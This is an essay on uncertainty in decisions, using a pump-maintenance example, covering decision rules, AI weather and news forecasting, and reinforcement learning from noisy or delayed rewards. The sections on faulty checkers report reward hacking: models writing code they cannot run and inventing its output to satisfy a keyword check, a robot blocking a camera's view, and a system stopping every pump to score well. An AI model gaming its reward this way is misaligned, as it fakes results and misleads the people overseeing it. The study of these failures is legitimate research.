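These examples support a common objection that the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model and on what people can measure. Badings and colleagues accept this. They call uncertainty "irreducible" when nobody can realistically gather the missing knowledge, and they admit that what counts as realistic "may boil down to a philosophical debate". A decision-maker usually faces the more practical question of whether the knowledge can be gathered before the decision. Opening the bearing would reveal more about its condition, but the plant would have to stop the line to do it, so the inspection can't help the plant decide whether to stop.

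Another objection concerns measurement. A common technique is to train several models on the same task and compare their probabilities:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each model's prediction + disagreement between the models

If every model gives a pump a 50% chance of failing, the models don't disagree and all the uncertainty looks aleatoric. If half the models give it 0% and half give it 100%, the average is still 50%, but each prediction is certain and all the uncertainty looks epistemic. However, models that learned from the same thin data may all give 50% because none of them has learned anything useful, in which case the uncertainty is epistemic even though the models agree.

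*Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty each work on the task meant for the other. The aleatoric measure was about as good as the epistemic one at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the epistemic measure was about as good as the aleatoric one at predicting noise in human labels. The paper concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty cannot be separated exactly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers have been using the two terms for many different concepts, and proposes definitions based on decision theory instead.

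That seems the right direction for physical decisions. A maintenance system needs the value of taking a particular measurement, which the plant can calculate, but not the share of its uncertainty that is aleatoric.

### The pump in numbers

Suppose stopping the line now costs $15,000 in lost output, and a pump failure before the weekend would cost $200,000. With a 10% chance of failure, letting the pump run has an expected cost of 0.10 × $200,000 = $20,000. Stopping is cheaper, so it is the right decision.

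The two costs are equal when the chance of failure is 15,000/200,000, or 7.5%. So the plant doesn't need a precise probability as long as it knows whether the true figure is above or below 7.5%.

With the oil test, the plant can do better than stopping every time, which costs $15,000. If there is metal in the oil, running the pump has an expected cost of $80,000, so the plant should stop it. If the oil is clean, running has an expected cost of $5,000, so the plant should keep the pump on. One pump in five has metal in its oil, so the average cost with the test is 0.2 × $15,000 + 0.8 × $5,000 = $7,000. The test saves $8,000 on average and is worth buying at any price below that.

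With a perfect forecast, the plant would stop only for the one pump in ten that was going to fail, at an average cost of $1,500. Relying on the oil test costs an average of $5,500 more because the test leaves some uncertainty about which pumps will fail.

### When nobody can supply the 10%

If the pump were a new design with no history, the probability would have no obvious source. The economist Frank Knight discussed such cases in 1921. The Decoder's *Deepmind shows how AI can deal with uncertainty* describes him as distinguishing risk, where people can compute the probabilities, as with dice, from ambiguity, where they cannot.

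In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that shows how people react to ambiguity. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. Many people prefer to draw from the urn with the known mixture when there is a prize for drawing red, and they still prefer it when the same prize is for drawing black. If they were maximizing their chance of winning, the first preference would mean that they think the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is below one half, and the second would mean that they think the same of black. The two chances have to add up to one, so no single probability can explain both choices.

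Some theorists think it is a mistake to prefer known odds. Howard Raiffa pointed out that a player can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, which gives a 50% chance of winning from the unknown urn whatever it contains. Others think the preference is reasonable. Raiffa's method doesn't help the plant, because the plant cannot arrange to benefit if the pump fails.

Repetition helps more. The Decoder describes experiments in which a DeepMind team trained agents to be sensitive to ambiguity by giving them advice from several other agents, which tended to disagree in unfamiliar situations. In urn games, the agents learned the mixture by drawing balls, which turned ambiguity into ordinary risk. In another game, an agent trained to seek ambiguity picked up more marbles of unknown value than its competitor, and got more bad ones but also considerably more good ones. A plant could also seek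 ambiguity by letting pumps of the new design run to see what happens, but each bad outcome would cost it $200,000.

Ellsberg was challenging the statistician Leonard Savage, who had argued in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that anyone with consistent preferences acts as if they had assigned a probability to every event. Savage limited the claim to what he called small worlds, in which the decision-maker can list every relevant state and consequence in advance. His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. With three actions and two possible states of the egg, the cook has six results to compare. Savage thought no one could fully plan even a picnic this way.

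The pump calculation is also a small world. Its two states, "lasts" and "fails", leave out the possibility that an overheated motor starts a fire. If that risk matters, $200,000 is the wrong figure, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error.

### Three rules and where they fail

Choosing the lowest expected cost works well for a company that makes many such decisions and can absorb the losses. But suppose a workshop has $100,000 in the bank and a pump with a 5% chance of failing. Running the pump has an expected cost of $10,000 and stopping it costs $15,000, so a workshop that follows this rule runs the pump and accepts a 5% chance of bankruptcy. It can correct for this by counting bankruptcy as worse than the bill alone, but then someone has to decide how much worse. Applying the rule also requires a probability of failure.

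Where there is only a range of probabilities, the plant can plan for the worst case, like the cautious tiger player. Badings and colleagues write this rule as

choose the policy π that maximizes min over *M* of E[*G*]

where *M* runs over all the models of the world that might be true and E[*G*] is the expected total reward of the policy under that model. Ten failures among 100 pumps are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%, which puts the expected cost of running between $10,000 and $36,000. Under the worst-case rule the plant plans for $36,000 and stops. With no range at all, the worst case is a certain failure, and a plant that followed the rule would stop for every odd noise, however harmless.

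A less pessimistic rule, associated with Savage, is based on regret, the difference between what an action costs and what the best action would have cost. The decision-maker picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose stopping costs $120,000 instead of $15,000. Under the worst-case rule, the plant should still stop the pump, because $120,000 is less than $200,000. But stopping a pump that would have lasted brings a regret of $120,000, while running one that fails brings a regret of only $80,000, so under the regret rule the plant should run it.

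Adding another option exposes the weakness of the regret rule. Suppose an outside firm offers to replace the pump for $190,000, test the old one until Saturday and refund $150,000 if the old one fails. For simplicity, assume the old pump fails in the test exactly when it would have failed in the plant.

| | Cost if the pump would last | Cost if it would fail | Largest regret without the offer | Largest regret with the offer |
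|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Keep running | $0 | $200,000 | $80,000 | $160,000 |
| Accept the offer | $190,000 | $40,000 | – | $190,000 |

The offer has the largest regret of the three options, so the plant turns it down. But the offer still changes the plant's choice from running the line to stopping it, because running now looks bad compared with the $40,000 the plant could have paid. It is hard to see why an offer the plant refuses should affect whether it stops the line.

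For a large plant with a hundred past cases, expected cost still seems the best guide, with extra caution when the range of plausible probabilities includes the break-even point. The worst-case rule makes more sense when one mistake could be ruinous.

### Judging a decision by its result

With the original figures, stopping the pump is right at a 10% chance of failure, even though it would have lasted nine times in ten. A manager who lets such pumps run will usually save $15,000 and appear to have decided well. Psychologists use the term "outcome bias" for judging a decision by its result.

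Suppose the manager thinks the true chance of failure is equally likely to be 5%, in which case running the pump is right, or 10%, in which case stopping it is. The manager runs the pump and it survives. The manager learns almost nothing from this, because survival had a probability of 95% under one hypothesis and 90% under the other. The probability of the 10% hypothesis falls from 50% to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.95) = 48.6%. A failure would have been more informative, raising it to 67%, but failures are rare. It would take 55 survivals in a row to make the manager 95% sure that running the pump was right.

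A learning system has the same trouble. If its reward is the money saved or lost, running the pump saves $15,000 in nine cases out of ten and loses $185,000 in the other. Running ten typical pumps therefore loses $50,000, so the system would learn the right decision from the average. But most short stretches of experience contain no failure, and from those it learns to run the pump.

Statisticians can calculate how many trials are enough to tell which of two policies is better. Suppose one policy succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%. With 100 trials of each, the difference between the observed success rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the true difference of 5 points. The worse policy will do at least as well as the better one about one time in four.

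A common standard is 5% significance and 80% power. That means accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and having an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real. The number of trials each policy needs is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With *p*₁ = 0.55 and *p*₂ = 0.50, this gives 7.85 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or roughly 1,560 trials of each policy and 3,120 in all. Because the difference enters as a square, telling 60% from 50% takes only about 385 trials of each, while telling 52.5% from 50% takes about 6,270.

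The factory would need to try each lubricant on about 430 pumps to find out whether the new one cuts the failure rate from 10% to 5%. At ten pumps a year, that would take 86 years. A coding model can make 860 attempts in an afternoon, and a test suite that gives the same result every time on the same code adds no noise.

### What longer reasoning can remove

A person might reasonably give a 50% chance that the millionth decimal digit of pi is even, just as they would with the covered coin. A computer can work out the digit without observing anything new, because the answer follows from what is already known, but no computation can reveal how the coin landed. Problems in mathematics are like the digit of pi, which is partly why AI systems have improved so much at them by reasoning for longer.

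In the factory, more reasoning can remove mistakes and oversights. A system might recognize that the vibration's frequency points to the bearing rather than a loose bolt, work out the 7.5% threshold, or think of testing the oil. Once it has used all its evidence, more reasoning can't reduce the remaining uncertainty, as with the coin. It may still produce a more detailed story about the bearing, but the system would be wrong to become more confident because of that detail.

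At that point, more computing can still improve estimates of what might happen and how likely each possibility is. Weather forecasters use it this way.

### A thousand possible hurricanes

The model that Alet and colleagues describe, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, produces a range of futures as follows:

1. It starts from the best available estimate of the weather around the world, now and six hours ago.
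2. It draws random numbers that slightly alter its own network, then predicts the weather and the position, strength and size of every tropical storm six hours ahead.
3. It uses that prediction as the new starting point and repeats the step until it reaches 15 days.
4. It does all this again with new random numbers, and with several networks that the team trained separately, until it has 50 or even 1,000 complete scenarios.
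5. The share of scenarios in which hurricane-force winds hit a town is the probability for that town. If 120 scenarios out of 1,000 do, it is 12%.

The random numbers represent uncertainty from chaos, and the separately trained networks represent uncertainty from gaps in what the model has learned. During training, the team scored the predictions with a proper scoring rule, which on average gives the best scores to accurate probabilities, so training did not push the model to predict a single future.

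On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day track forecasts were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for the leading conventional system. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that normally takes about a decade. A decision-maker also needs the range of forecast scenarios to be as wide as the actual errors. For storm tracks it nearly always was, but for wind strength it was slightly too narrow, so the model was somewhat overconfident.

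The extra scenarios matter for rare events. If a town has a 1% chance of extreme winds, 50 scenarios will include none with extreme winds about 60% of the time, while 1,000 will almost certainly include several. Alet and colleagues measured the benefit with the same kind of calculation as in the pump example, comparing the cost of protection with the loss it prevents. For people whose possible loss is a thousand times the cost of protecting themselves, 1,000 scenarios seven days ahead were worth more than 50 scenarios five days ahead.

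The model has continued to do well in live use. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that up to September 6 of the 2026 season, it beat the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes how, in October, the model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would make landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. This is much weaker evidence than the season's averages because it is only one storm.

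Even with a more accurate forecast, people still have to decide how to use it. Lowry notes that the model's forecasts can swing from one run to the next, as they did for Hurricane Lowell, even though its errors for that storm were smaller than the center's. The center's forecasters change their predicted track gradually, knowingly giving up some accuracy, because officials who must order an evacuation can act more easily on a steady forecast.

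### Forecasting the news

Political and economic events have no equations to simulate, but AI has advanced quickly there too. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Typical questions from spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by a certain date. In summer 2026 the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Their lead had been:

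| Period | Professionals' lead, points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer result is a tie, with a p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. This does not prove that the teams are equal. *FutureEval Spring Results* records that the professionals answered only 99 questions in spring, and a comparison of that size can miss a modest difference. In summer, four of the ten professionals also finished above every individual bot.

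People and machines also compete in the Metaculus Cup. Metaculus's own bots finished 37th, 23rd and 33rd in the three cups before summer 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, though specialized systems were already doing better. On August 20, with the summer cup still running, a bot was in the lead and AI held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). AI systems finished first and second, the first win for an AI in the cup. One cup is a small sample too, but a win and a tie in the same summer make it hard to argue that the best systems are still well behind.

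Jutarnji list's report on the cup, *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), raises the question of whether prediction has limits that neither people nor AI can pass. We can't answer this directly from the scores. Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a high hit rate means little if the questions were easy, so one can only compare forecasters on the same questions. When people and machines tie, they may both be near the limit, or they may be missing the same things.

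The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs another test called ForecastBench, announced in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up with the best human forecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). But *The copier line*, an analysis of the questions for which forecasters were shown a market price, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price and that none demonstrably beat it. The price may already have reflected nearly everything anyone could know. The hurricane results are a reason for caution, since 370 km might also have looked like a limit before a new method reduced it to 230 km.

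### Many cases and known outcomes

Forecasts of storms and news events are easier to learn from and score than most physical decisions, because there are many similar cases and the outcomes become known, usually within days or months. The hurricane model learned from nearly 5,000 past storms as well as decades of global weather data, and a forecasting bot can answer hundreds of questions in a season. Chance still decides individual cases, but it averages out over enough of them, and the better forecaster scores higher.

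Even in forecasting, some questions lack these advantages. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus asks only about the near future, which limits what its results can show. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest here, but the objection is fair because the answer to a question about 2050 won't be available to improve a forecasting system this year.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but considers it open whether this holds for conditional ones, such as how an election victory for one party would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Decisions depend on conditional forecasts, because the plant needs to know what will happen if it stops the line and what will happen if it doesn't. The plant can check only the forecast for the action it takes, whereas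 a hurricane forecaster can check every forecast because the forecast doesn't change the storm's path.

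## Delayed and noisy rewards

Many factory decisions get a score in the end. If a plant switches to a new bearing grease, its accounts will eventually show whether it spends less on repairs. But that score is much harder to learn from than a mark on a mathematics problem.

A reward is delayed if it arrives long after the action, noisy if it can be wrong, and sparse if one number covers many actions. These problems can occur separately. A long proof gets a single mark, so its reward is sparse, but the mark arrives within seconds and is correct. A cheap flow meter gives a reading every second, but many are wrong. An election forecaster gets one accurate result, months after the forecast. The grease example has all three problems, because the plant must wait a year for a repair bill that covers hundreds of decisions and includes some repairs booked to the wrong machine.

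### Which decision earned the reward

Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions caused a later result. RLVR gives every word in an attempt the same credit and relies on repeated attempts to distinguish the words that helped from those that didn't.

When a reward covers a longer sequence of decisions, it takes more cases to judge any one of them. Suppose the plant makes 50 maintenance decisions a year and each adds the same amount of random variation to the annual bill. To judge one decision from the annual bill, the plant needs about 50 times as many cases as it would if it could see that decision's own cost. This is because the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the variance, and the bill includes the variance from all 50 decisions.

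A learned value function can reduce this noise. The value *V*(*s*) of a state is the total reward a policy can expect from that state onwards, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the same total if the next action is *a*. The difference, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*), is the action's advantage. GRPO estimates the advantage from a group of attempts, but many other methods train a second network to predict *V*.

With such a network, a system can score an action before the final result is in. For example, the network might predict that a pump will cost $40,000 over the next year. A mechanic realigns the shaft for $5,000, the vibration drops, and the prediction falls to $25,000. The estimated advantage of realigning the shaft is $40,000 − $25,000 − $5,000 = $10,000, which the system can calculate the same afternoon. But the network must first learn from pumps whose costs are known, and if it underestimates the costs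 of pumps with low vibration, the system will overrate any action that reduces vibration.

Most reinforcement learning also discounts later rewards. Each step of waiting multiplies a reward by a factor γ, usually slightly below one, so the total is

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Discounting keeps the total reward finite when a task has no end, and it reduces the noise from distant events. It can also make a large later loss count for very little. If a system decides once an hour with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a $200,000 failure 30 days away counts as $200,000 × 0.99⁷²⁰, or about $144. The system would accept a guaranteed failure in 30 days to save $150 today. With γ = 0.999, the failure counts as about $97,000, but other events that month also add much more noise to the total the system learns from.

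### Waiting for the next correction

Delayed rewards slow learning even when it is clear which action earned them. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains models on their own forecasts of real events. At 20:00 each day, a model searches the web and forecasts events that will be settled the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the results, adds the rewards to the stored attempts and updates the model. Over successive rounds, three open models became more accurate and better calibrated, with stated probabilities closer to how often the events happened.

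DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 rounds of attempts and corrections, which would take 28 years at one round a day. A system can make more forecasts each day, and Han and colleagues set theirs to keep 500 questions out of about 2,000, but it still has to wait for the results. A plant can likewise test a grease on many pumps at once, but it can't use the results to improve the grease until the pumps have run. If that takes a year, the machines and the policy that chose the grease may both have changed by then.

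### Early substitutes for late results

People who can't wait for a result often measure something earlier that predicts it. Cancer researchers may use the size of a tumour in place of survival, for example, which makes tumour size a surrogate endpoint. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome:

1. Researchers take older records that contain both the early measurements and the final outcome, and fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the measurements.
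2. They run a new experiment and collect only the early measurements.
3. They apply the formula to everyone in the experiment and compare the average prediction for people who got the treatment with that for people who did not.

They tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, which raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points over nine years. An estimate based only on employment in the first six quarters would have been 11.7 points, because the benefit later faded. An index that combined employment, earnings and welfare payments from those six quarters, using a formula fitted to people in three other places, gave 6.1 points. With only one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1 points, so the early measurements still have to cover enough time.

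The method requires a fair comparison between treated and untreated people, and the formula from the old records must still hold in the new setting. The treatment must also affect the late outcome only through the early measurements, a condition called surrogacy. Suppose the plant's records show that pumps with little vibration last longer. If a thick grease muffled vibration without slowing bearing wear, the formula would wrongly predict that the grease makes pumps last longer. The plant could not detect this error from its old records and the early readings alone. Athey and colleagues prove that if surrogacy can fail and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, such data are consistent with an effect of any size.

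The short-term effect of a change can be the opposite of its long-term effect. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that Facebook weakened the quality rules in its ranking system for a random group of users, and that removing the rules against clickbait and pages full of advertisements had the largest effect. These users were more active than others by most measures after one month, but less active after two years. A system rewarded for activity in the first month would have learned to show people more clickbait.

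Reversals like this seem to be rare. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix in which decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. But two months is a short time, and people had chosen the changes to test. A learning system tries whatever raises its reward, so it may find the exceptions more often than people do.

The choice of substitute also matters when a system learns a policy from it. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies by the revenue they brought in over 18 months. A policy trained on a surrogate index detectably beat the existing policy, but one trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not.

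### How wrong a check can be

Rewards that arrive at once can still be wrong. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much error RLVR can tolerate when a checker makes mistakes at random. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The result depends on

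*J* = TPR − FPR

A checker that accepts 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones has *J* = 0.7, while one that decides by coin toss has *J* = 0.

To see why *J* matters, let *p* be the share of the model's attempts that are wrong. The average reward is TPR × (1 − *p*) + FPR × *p*, which equals TPR − *Jp*. Subtracting this from the expected reward for each kind of attempt gives its average advantage:

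- correct attempt: TPR − (TPR − *Jp*) = *Jp*
- wrong attempt: FPR − (TPR − *Jp*) = −*J*(1 − *p*)

If half the attempts are wrong and *J* = 0.7, these are +0.35 and −0.35, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 for a perfect checker. The checker's errors weaken the signal but don't change its direction. If *J* is negative, the signs swap and training makes wrong answers more likely.

In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, Rad and colleagues derive the speed at which *p* changes:

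d*p*/d*t* = −η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive or zero, so the sign of *J* determines whether wrong answers die out or take over.

They tested this by training a small model on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program against unit tests, then flipped some of the results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 updates, the results were:

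| Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | *J* | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model improved even when the checker rejected 70% of correct programs, but it lost nearly all its ability when *J* fell just below zero. At the same *J*, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones.

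The theory also predicts that a model trained with any positive *J* will eventually become as good as one trained with a perfect checker. The experiment can't confirm this, because the noisy runs were still behind when training ended. The prediction doesn't hold if trainers penalize the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, as DeepSeek did. The theory then predicts that the model will settle at a level that depends on *J*.

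Random errors also slowed learning in most of the other experiments covered by *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. In one study, a model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training without errors. But a different model collapsed with 30% flipped, even though *J* was still 0.4. A third gained 21 points from completely random rewards, for reasons that researchers still dispute. *J* is a useful guide to the effects of random errors, but a model's earlier training also matters.

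### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

A camera might check whether a robot has gripped a part. If glare sometimes causes wrong readings, the robot has little control over them, and *J* is a fair measure of the damage. But the camera may also register success whenever the robot's hand hides the part, in which case the robot can earn the reward by putting its hand in the way.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used deliberately faulty checkers to train models to add and subtract decimal numbers. One checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The models learned to write code they couldn't run and then make up its result. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct. When the required word was "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. This did less harm because a model can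 begin with "Certainly" and still calculate correctly.

Another checker is closer to a physical measurement because it accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one. By about the 50th step, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave. TPR and FPR were both close to 100%, so *J* was about zero and the models had almost nothing left to learn from. Egashira and colleagues made the checker stricter by accepting errors on only one side of the right answer. The stricter checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because it pushed them towards answers that were consistently too high or too low. A scale that accepts overfilled bags but not underfilled ones would make the same kind of error.

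So a measurement of *J* taken before training can soon be badly out of date. Using a correct checker on one training step in ten recovered most of the lost learning when the models had merely stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. A plant might similarly open some of its machines for careful inspection, though inspecting half of them would be expensive.

Models don't exploit every systematic error. Gupta and Joshi describe a set of real programming tests that accepted some incorrect programs. These errors raised training rewards by about 8 points, but accuracy on other problems hardly changed.

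### Scoring a forecast when chance decides

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, even a perfectly accurate report of the outcome is a noisy measure of how good a forecast was. As with the hurricane model, the remedy is a proper scoring rule, under which forecasting the true probability gives the best score on average. One such rule is the log score, which is ln(*p*) if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, where *p* is the forecast. Scores closer to zero are better.

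| Forecast | Score if it happens (70%) | Score if it does not (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |

The forecast of 0.9 scores better in 70% of cases, but it scores so much worse in the other 30% that its average is lower. In general, if the true chance is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of *q* ln(*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* = *q*.

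A simpler reward can encourage overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a forecaster who gives it probability *p* earns *p* if it happens and 1 − *p* if it doesn't. The expected reward is 0.3 + 0.4*p*, which is highest when the forecast is 100%.

Even with a proper scoring rule, the learning algorithm can remove the incentive to forecast accurately. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains one forecast of 0.9 and one of 0.7. The 0.9 forecast scores 0.126 above the group's mean if the event happens and 0.549 below it if it doesn't. Its average advantage is 0.7 × 0.126 − 0.3 × 0.549 = −0.077, so training correctly moves the model away from 0.9. But the original form of GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the advantage to +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. The average becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so the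 model learns to be overconfident.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this effect in practice. They used the results of real experiments to train a language model to predict whether disturbing one gene would strongly affect a cell. With the division, the model's stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 29 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 points without it. Accuracy on the yes-or-no question was almost the same either way, so a trainer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

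### Training on news that has already happened

Forecasters can avoid most of the delay by practising on the past. *Future-as-Label* describes how a team at the company Lightning Rod Labs did this:

1. They froze a collection of news articles at a chosen date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen afterwards. All the training events took place after the model's own knowledge ended, so it could not remember the answers.
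2. The model, Qwen3-32B, saw only information from before the chosen date. It reasoned about each question four times and gave a probability each time.
3. A second model looked up the outcome in later news. It never saw the forecasts, so the first model had no way of learning to influence it.
4. The log score served as the reward, and the update compared each attempt with the mean of its group, without dividing by the standard deviation.

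The team trained the model on 5,120 questions, in only 160 batches of 32. They tested it on 293 questions from Metaculus with the Brier score, another proper scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The model's score fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so the untrained model was little better than that. The trained model also beat an untrained model about seven times its size, which scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the original untrained model gave 0.239, so most of the improvement came from training rather than from averaging out random variation.

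This is good evidence that a model can learn from outcomes that depend partly on chance, even with only a few thousand examples. But that model did not have to decide what to look up. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search for its own evidence in an archive that excluded anything published after the forecast date. The model also forecast each event on several dates, so one outcome could score several forecasts, and 1,028 events produced 3,965 training tasks.

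On two sets of questions about events from March to May 2026, the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 and from 0.612 to 0.528. These questions could have more than two answers, so the scores are not comparable with those from Metaculus. Spreading the probability evenly over the answers would have scored 0.771 and 0.680. Training on several dates worked better than training on one, and the model improved both at finding evidence and at turning it into probabilities.

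Credit assignment remains a problem even here. One version of the model kept a notebook from one date to the next. A note from the first week might improve a forecast in the fourth, but training credited each date only with its own score, so the note would get no credit for that improvement. Ye and colleagues leave credit assignment across dates to future work.

### When the action changes the outcome

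*Future-as-Label* limits its method to outcomes that are "independent of the model". A court's verdict doesn't depend on what the model forecasts, so it can be used to score any number of forecasts. An action, however, usually reveals only its own result. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of a message sent to one department. If that was the wrong department, nobody learns which one would have been right.

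A proper scoring rule can also reward the wrong decisions when the forecaster can influence the outcome. Suppose the maintenance system earns the log score for predicting whether a pump will fail by Saturday, and also decides whether to stop it. If it runs a pump with a 10% chance of failure, its best expected score is 0.1 × ln(0.1) + 0.9 × ln(0.9) = −0.325. If it stops the pump, it can predict with certainty that the pump won't fail and score 0, the highest possible score. It would therefore learn to stop every pump, whatever the cost to the plant. The reward for the decision has to include the costs of stopping and of failure, as the earlier calculation did.

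The plant could still learn about the option it normally rejects by sometimes choosing at random. If a pump has an 8% chance of failure, running it has an expected cost of $16,000, while stopping it costs $15,000. Tossing a coin to decide whether to run such pumps would cost only $500 more per pump on average than always stopping them, and the plant would find out how many of the pumps it ran failed. For a pump with metal in its oil and a 40% chance of failure, each trial run would cost an extra $65,000 on average.

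## Rewards that nobody can observe or agree on

Some rewards never arrive, however long a system waits. When doctors give a patient a drug, nobody can see how the same patient would have done without it. When a robot waters plants in an empty house, it gets no report of whether they thrive or rot. A heating controller in a shared office can measure the temperature exactly but has no agreed score to aim for, because some staff want the room warmer and others want it cooler. Better instruments would help the robot, but not the doctors or the heating controller.

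### The outcome of the action not taken

A patient's outcome would be *Y*(1) with a drug and *Y*(0) without it. The drug's effect on that patient is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), but researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes. The other, which would have happened under the action not taken, is the counterfactual outcome. Researchers can still estimate the average effect over many patients, provided that those who got the drug were otherwise like those who didn't.

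In ordinary records they often aren't. Suppose 200 patients look alike in a hospital's database, but the doctors at the bedside can see that 100 are severely ill and 100 mildly ill. The drug cuts everyone's risk of death by 10 percentage points, from 60% to 50% for the severely ill and from 20% to 10% for the others. The doctors give it mostly to the severely ill:

| | Severely ill | Mildly ill | Deaths |
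|---|---|---|---|
| Got the drug | 80 | 20 | 40 + 2 = 42 of 100 |
| Did not get it | 20 | 80 | 12 + 16 = 28 of 100 |

The drug seems to raise the death rate from 28% to 42%. Severity influences both the treatment and the outcome, which statisticians call confounding. A system that learned from these records would withhold a drug that helps everyone, and more records of the same kind would only increase its confidence in the wrong conclusion. If the doctors had assigned the drug by coin toss, each group would have had about 50 severely ill and 50 mildly ill patients. The death rates would then have been about 30% with the drug and 40% without it, which is the drug's true effect.

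### Judging a new policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well a new policy would do from records made under an old one. A common method, importance sampling, gives each record a weight:

weight = product over all steps of (probability of the recorded action under the new policy ÷ its probability under the old policy)

The estimate is the weighted average of the recorded rewards. Suppose doctors start a drug in a quarter of the patients of a certain kind, and the new policy would start it in all of them. Each patient who got the drug has a weight of 4, and the rest have a weight of 0. This works well for a single decision if the database contains everything the doctors acted on.

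Estimating a new policy's death rate by weighting past patient records becomes unreliable over a long series of decisions. Suppose the policy always makes one definite choice, and clinicians agree with it at 80% of steps. A record that departs from the policy even once gets a weight of zero. If agreement is independent across steps, only 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of 20-step records follow the policy throughout. That leaves about 12 of 1,000 patients, and one death more or less among them changes the estimated death rate by about 8 percentage points.

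| Agreement at each step | 20-step records that agree throughout | 120-step records that agree throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | about 2 in a trillion |
| 95% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 82% | 30% |

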